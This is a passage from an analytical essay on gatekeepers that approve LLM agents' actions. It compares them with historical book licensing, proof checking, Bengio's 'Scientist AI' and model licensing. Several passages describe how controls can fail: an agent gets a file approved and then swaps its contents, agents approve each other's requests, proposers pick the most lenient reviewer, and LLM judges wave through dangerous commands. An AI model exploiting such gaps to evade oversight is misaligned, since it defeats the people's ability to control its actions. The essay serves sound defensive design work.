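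*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a system in which a fixed program, rather than a model, decides whether an agent's actions may run. A separate program executes the approved actions inside a sandbox. The system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% with no controls to 7.7%, and wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Without the sandbox, 30.8% of attacks would have succeeded. Jing also had three language models judge actions, instructing them to require explicit approval for anything dangerous. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, partly because one treated a mere request to execute something as explicit approval.

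Testing also exposed a flaw in how Jing's system recorded approvals. An early version approved a description of the action, so an agent could get a file approved, replace its contents and run the replacement. The final version ties each approval to the file's exact contents and lets the agent use that approval only once. The English licensers of 1637 kept a copy of each manuscript to guard against the same kind of substitution.

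### Delay, responsibility and the easiest approver

Gatekeepers that decide in sequence each have their own queue. If each can handle 100 proposals an hour and about 90 arrive, adding a second gatekeeper doubles the average time to a verdict from 6 minutes to about 12. Gatekeepers that decide at the same time add less delay, but all of them must review everything. False blocks also build up along a chain. Ten independent gatekeepers that each refuse 1% of good proposals will together refuse almost 10%.

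The formulas assume that approvers are equally careful no matter how many others there are. People may not be, especially if each can point to the other afterwards, as Galileo's two approvers could. If two approvers relax because of each other and their individual miss rates rise from 17% to more than 41%, the pair misses more than one careful approver would, even if their errors are independent. If their errors are correlated with ρ = 0.5, this happens once their miss rates exceed about 27%. A model doesn't read less carefully because another model will read after it, but the engineers who set its threshold may be less strict if they know there is a second check.

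When a proposal needs only one gatekeeper's approval, the proposer can look for the most lenient gatekeeper. Suppose one gatekeeper misses 5% of harmful proposals and another misses 30%. If the operator assigns each proposal at random and allows one attempt, 17.5% of the harmful ones get through. If the proposer can choose the more lenient gatekeeper, 30% get through, and if it can try both, 33.5% do. Catholic canon law limits this by requiring an author to tell the second bishop about the first one's refusal, and an operator could likewise tell each gatekeeper about any earlier refusals. The operator must also stop agents from appointing their own reviewers. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, agents can in effect approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

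Polyarchy still has an advantage for unusual work, because a good proposal that one gatekeeper rejects as too unfamiliar may get past another if their standards differ.

### A chain under one authority

The church's chain of censor, bishop and, for members of religious orders, superior was a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. It protected against one careless reader, because the bishop might notice a heresy the censor had missed. But the bishop chose the censor, and everyone in the chain answered to Rome and judged the manuscript by the same doctrine. Where Rome's standard was wrong, as it was about the motion of the earth, a third approver would have refused the same good books as the first two. For the church, this agreement was largely the purpose of the system, since an imprimatur was supposed to mean the same thing in every diocese.

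A company might give three of its own models the same policy and transcript, and require all three to approve. This reduces random errors, but a gap in the policy will affect all three verdicts. A reviewer from another company would not close that gap if it received the same policy.

### When one gatekeeper is enough

A second gatekeeper must save more than its reviews and extra false blocks cost. Suppose a review costs one cent, blocking a good command costs ten cents, and 1 command in 1,000 is harmful. With the error rates in the first table and ρ = 0.5 for both kinds of error, requiring a second approval pays only if a wrongly approved command costs more than about $150 on average. At ρ = 0.9, the figure is about $700. Most wrongly approved commands in a project under version control cost far less than that, because the user can undo them in minutes. An operator could therefore require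 a second approval only for actions that are much more expensive to get wrong, such as deleting a production database.

A single gatekeeper is also the better choice when it is much more accurate than any available partner, as Kohli's results suggest, or when every available reviewer would read the same evidence. In those cases, improving that gatekeeper makes more sense. On Yang and colleagues' vaguely worded tasks, stating the scope cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%. Requiring approval from a second gatekeeper that also missed 58% would have cut it only to about 46% if ρ were 0.5.

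## Alternatives to prior approval by judgement

An operator who adds more gatekeepers still has every proposal judged before it takes effect. England stopped requiring prior approval for books in 1695 and relied instead on punishing people after they had published harmful ones.

### Correction afterwards

The Licensing Act expired that May, after the House of Commons took up Locke's objections to the Stationers and refused to renew it. Several bills to restore licensing failed over the following years. The limits on where people could print lapsed too, and within about a year there were presses in Bristol and Shrewsbury. London got its first daily newspaper in 1702.

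The government could still punish publications it disliked. Publishing something that brought the government into contempt was seditious libel, and truth was no defence. Until Parliament changed this in 1792, judges generally let the jury decide only whether the defendant had published the words, and decided for themselves whether the words were criminal. Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory in 1703 for a satirical pamphlet about religious dissenters. In 1719 the government hanged a young printer, John Matthews, for a pamphlet supporting the exiled Stuart claimant to the throne. The copyright act of 1710 gave copyright owners a right to sue. Parliament brought prior approval back for plays in 1737 and kept it until 1968.

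A licence had told a printer in advance that he was probably safe. Under the new system he had to guess what a court would say, so a nervous printer might turn down a lawful book, and no one would record the refusal.

Correction afterwards works when somebody will notice the harm and can undo it. Let H be the loss if a harmful action stands, R the cost of undoing it, and d the probability that somebody undoes it in time. The expected loss from a harmful action is then

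H* = dR + (1 − d)H.

A gatekeeper is worth adding only if the share of H* it prevents exceeds the cost of its reviews and false blocks. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a review costs one cent, and a false block costs ten cents. With auto mode's original error rates (17% of harmful actions missed and 0.4% of harmless ones blocked), the gatekeeper pays for itself once H* is above about $12.50.

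Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file that is under version control. Restoring it takes the user two minutes, or $2 of his time, and losing it for good would cost him $500. If he notices 99% of such deletions, H* is about $7, and it is cheaper to let the agent work and restore files when needed. If he notices only 90%, H* is about $52 and the gatekeeper is worth having. Restoring the file is equally easy in both cases, so being able to undo a mistake is not enough unless the user is also likely to notice it.

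The agent must also be unable to destroy the means of correction. Version control can't restore work that the user never saved to it, and an agent that can overwrite the project's history or delete the backups can turn a mistake that would cost $2 to fix into a permanent one. Those few actions need prior approval even where the agent can do everything else without it.

Publishing a secret usually fails the test. A leaked password does little harm if the company replaces it before anyone uses it. But if the secret is a patient's diagnosis, deleting the page doesn't remove the copies that strangers have made, so d is close to zero and H* is about equal to H. A court can order the company to pay the patient, but money doesn't make the diagnosis private again. A court also can't collect more than the company owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters.

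The pillory presumably made other pamphleteers more careful, but a fine does not deter an AI agent, so the penalty has to fall on whoever built or used it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would help third parties harmed by an action that a gatekeeper should have blocked, provided they find out what happened.

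### Checking a proof

An operator could demand better evidence than a reviewer's opinion when the possible harm is irreversible. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set out to build a gatekeeper that requires a mathematical proof. ARIA announced £59 million for the project over four years in *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024).

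Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, starts from a weakness of testing. Tests can reveal that a model is unsafe, but they say little about situations nobody tried. A proof can cover every starting condition in a defined range, even an infinite one. For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a world model, a mathematical description of how the power stations, lines and customers behave, including what is uncertain.
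2. They write a specification of what must not happen. It might cap the probability that the controller injures somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. AI systems search for a proof that the controller meets the specification within the world model, and write it out as a certificate.
4. A small program, whose own correctness people have proved, checks the certificate. The controller goes into service only if the certificate passes.

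If the safety check on the main controller fails during operation, a more cautious backup takes over. The backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees.

The third step is the hardest, but an untrusted AI system can do it, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some patience, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a few seconds, regardless of who suggested the numbers or why. The checker tests each step of the certificate against fixed rules, so it treats a note claiming that a manager has already approved the controller as an invalid step. The rule engine in Zanolini's payment experiment could not be persuaded for the same reason, though it could only compare fields. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) adds that a proof is harder to game than a set of software tests, since a proof has to hold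 in all cases, while a program can pass tests by handling only the cases tested.

The drawback of a proof checker is that it blocks every safe controller whose safety nobody manages to prove, and for complicated systems that could be most of them. Better AI should reduce these false blocks, because it can find more proofs without anyone having to trust it more.

The first two steps still require judgement. A valid proof guarantees nothing about the grid if the world model is wrong. If the specification covers injuries from equipment but not hospitals losing power, the checker will pass a controller that cuts off a hospital. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the world models. He also expected AI systems to help write them, so a model that can't fool the checker might still persuade an engineer to accept a weak specification. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable,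 which is as much a political question as a mathematical one.

With coding agents, much of the difficulty can lie in the specification. Nobody can prove that an agent has followed or violated the instruction "Clean up old branches" until somebody decides which branches count. Once the user has said "only the ones on my machine that I merged before June", an ordinary program can check the command, and hardly any proof is needed. Proof checking works where people can define harm and model the surroundings well enough for the proof to hold in practice. That may be possible for an electricity grid, but it mostly isn't yet for an agent's whole working day, which includes e-mails and incomplete requests.

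### Why ARIA changed course

The gatekeeper was also meant to make an international agreement possible. A developer that waits for proofs will fall behind rivals that don't, so Dalrymple hoped to show that the safe route was quick and profitable enough for everyone to agree to take it. He estimated that this would require the research to take under 15 years and to provide more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI during that time.

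Both halves of the plan have since changed. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main phase of work on specialised AI systems for building and verifying world models and controllers. General-purpose models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and he now expected many of the necessary skills to develop without ARIA's funding. He told ARIA's interviewer that he would probably have picked none of the applicants anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis from May 2026 that reuses the old title, Ammann confirmed that ARIA had moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. She also reported that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that can withstand cyberattacks.

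None of this refutes the idea of checking proofs. ARIA said its conviction was unchanged, and Ammann points to an earlier American military programme in which formally verified software, including some on a crewed helicopter, held up under sustained attack by testers. But the proofs took so much work that the method scaled badly, and software is far easier to verify than an agent acting in the world. The expectation that competitors would agree to wait for proofs turned out to be wrong. This kind of gatekeeper works only if everyone adopts it, which was never a requirement for auto mode.

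As AI does more of the proving, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and much of the new programme aims to help people audit them. One planned tool would monitor a running system for observations that don't fit its world model. This is a sensible protection against ossification, because a proof remains valid even after the grid it describes has changed.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

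Where no formal model exists, a gatekeeper could at least estimate the danger honestly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but does not pursue goals. One of its three intended uses is to double-check the actions that agents propose. Bengio's rule in *Introducing LawZero* is to reject any action that is likely to cause harm.

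The proposal responds to a worry about training ordinary language models to imitate people and then rewarding them for answers that users like. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that this training can produce goals nobody asked for, which might appear as flattery or, in a more capable model, as deception. A gatekeeper with such goals might approve an action to please people, or even to help the agent it was supposed to check.

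LawZero, the non-profit research organisation that Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, relies on two features of the training to prevent this. The first separates facts from claims. An ordinary model would learn from the sentence "this drug is safe", whereas the Scientist AI would learn that a certain leaflet contains that claim and would have to explain why. The reason could be that the drug is safe or that its maker wrote the leaflet.

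The second feature, consequence invariance, means that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, so it gains nothing by steering events. A forecaster who earns a bonus whenever a forecast comes true does have something to gain. If he announces that a bank is about to collapse, frightened customers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse, which earns him the bonus.

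*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team that Bengio led, presents a formal version of this argument. It concludes that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and training penalises the inaccurate probabilities this would require.

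So far the Scientist AI is mostly a theory, with experiments planned to test it. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate the Scientist AI's core components. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction, so nobody can yet compare its miss rate with auto mode's.

I would expect its honesty to matter less to that miss rate than its knowledge.

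If 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, a predictor that gives every command a 0.1% chance of harm is honest and perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish a deletion from a directory listing. LawZero concedes that its safety case does not cover honest mistakes, and most misses by today's gatekeepers appear to be honest mistakes. A Scientist AI would also learn from much of the same text as the agents it checks, so it could share their blind spots.

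Another objection is that a rule against actions "likely" to cause harm would let through some that are too risky. A command with a 2% chance of wiping a production database is unlikely to cause harm, but the gatekeeper should still refuse it because the loss would be so large. Even with an honest estimate of the probability, whoever runs the gatekeeper still decides where to set the threshold and what counts as harm, and can decide both in the company's favour.

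Many coding agent errors are also not obviously harmful unless one knows what the user allowed. The operator could ask the predictor a different question, such as how likely the user would be to object on seeing the command. That might work well, since a good predictor could guess unstated rules from how teams usually behave, but it would need testing on vague requests like those that other gatekeepers failed on.

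Finally, the safety case covers the predictor but not everything people may build around it. LawZero puts actions such as web searches in separate code that people can audit, and says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems. The proposal works as a gatekeeper if the predictor can interpret the actions of agents at least as capable as itself, quickly and cheaply enough to check every action. Its honesty would then be an advantage over a model trained to please.

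### Appeal and escalation

Any of these gatekeepers will sometimes refuse good work, and an appeal can correct this without loosening the rule for everyone. An appeal needs a stated reason for the refusal, a different decider and a record of the case. A user who learns that the classifier mistook a test database for a live one can supply the missing fact instead of just repeating the request. The decider should be different because the same model, given the same text, will usually make the same mistake. The record should contain the exact action, the evidence the gatekeeper had and the rule it applied, so that the second decider judges the same case and the operator can spot a rule whose refusals are often overturned.

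Settele, the Roman astronomer, had a full appeal in 1820, but he waited about seven months for a ruling. Coding agents are much faster but offer only parts of an appeal. In auto mode, the user can overrule most refusals, but the classifier usually gives no reasons. Codex gives reasons but sends the case back to the same reviewer. Anthropic doesn't describe any way to appeal its chat classifiers' decisions to a person.

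Withholding a classifier's reasons makes it harder to game. An operator could give the reasons to the user but not the agent, which would preserve most of the benefit for honest users, though not when the user is the attacker.

Appeals work only if refusals are rare enough for someone to read each case. Auto mode's two stages together made 40 wrong refusals per 10,000 calls, which would take a person two hours to review at three minutes each. The first stage alone made 850, which would take more than 42 hours.

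Users who decide appeals carelessly also let harmful actions through. In Anthropic's study, testers approved about 85% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If users appealed a tenth of all correct refusals and approved them at the same rate, a miss rate of 17% would rise to 24%. People who have just seen a refusal will probably read more carefully, but appeals can only raise the miss rate, because only refusals get appealed.

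People also need a way to appeal a proof checker's decisions, but the appeal should be against the specification, since a valid proof leaves nothing to dispute. Ammann lists contestability among the unsolved problems for the institutions around such systems.

### Approving a whole model

Governments are considering a different kind of prior approval, which applies to a model before its release. On 3 December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the bill as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would play a central part in the evaluations. The SAFE AI Act, which like the MONITOR Act is not law, would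 instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.

The American government already has some say over model launches. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites a report from 8 July that the administration had then cleared the company to launch the model broadly, and considers this de facto government approval. The MONITOR Act would make this informal practice a legal requirement, which would at least give developers a procedure to rely on and outsiders something to inspect.

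The default when an evaluator runs out of time matters as much here as it does for a classifier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another proposed framework, under which a federal body called CAISI must evaluate a model before release but can't block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. Such a rule fails open, as American drug law did before 1962, and its force depends on how many evaluators CAISI can hire.

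This kind of approval resembles drug approval more than the licensing of doctors or books, because one decision covers every later use of the product. An evaluator can spend weeks on a model, while a gatekeeper has only seconds to judge a command. But the evaluator can't know what a particular user will authorise. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 output in a million is harmful, an evaluator would need about three million test outputs with no harmful ones, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

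The decision is also all or nothing. Suppose a model would produce a billion good answers and 1,000 harmful ones. Refusing the model would block all of them, and approving it without further checks would allow all of them. A gatekeeper that checks each answer, with a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 0.05%, would let 50 harmful answers through and refuse 500,000 good ones. But it can't help if a thief copies the model and runs it without the gatekeeper.

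The case for prior approval of a whole model is strongest when a company plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Once the weights are published, anybody can keep a copy, and no regulator can recall every copy. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still withdraw it when problems appear, although it can't undo harm already done.

If a model stays on the company's servers, a regulator could approve the model and its gatekeeper together, provided the gatekeeper's miss rate stays below a stated level. The company would then need fresh approval to loosen the gatekeeper, just as a Catholic publisher needs a new imprimatur for a changed edition.
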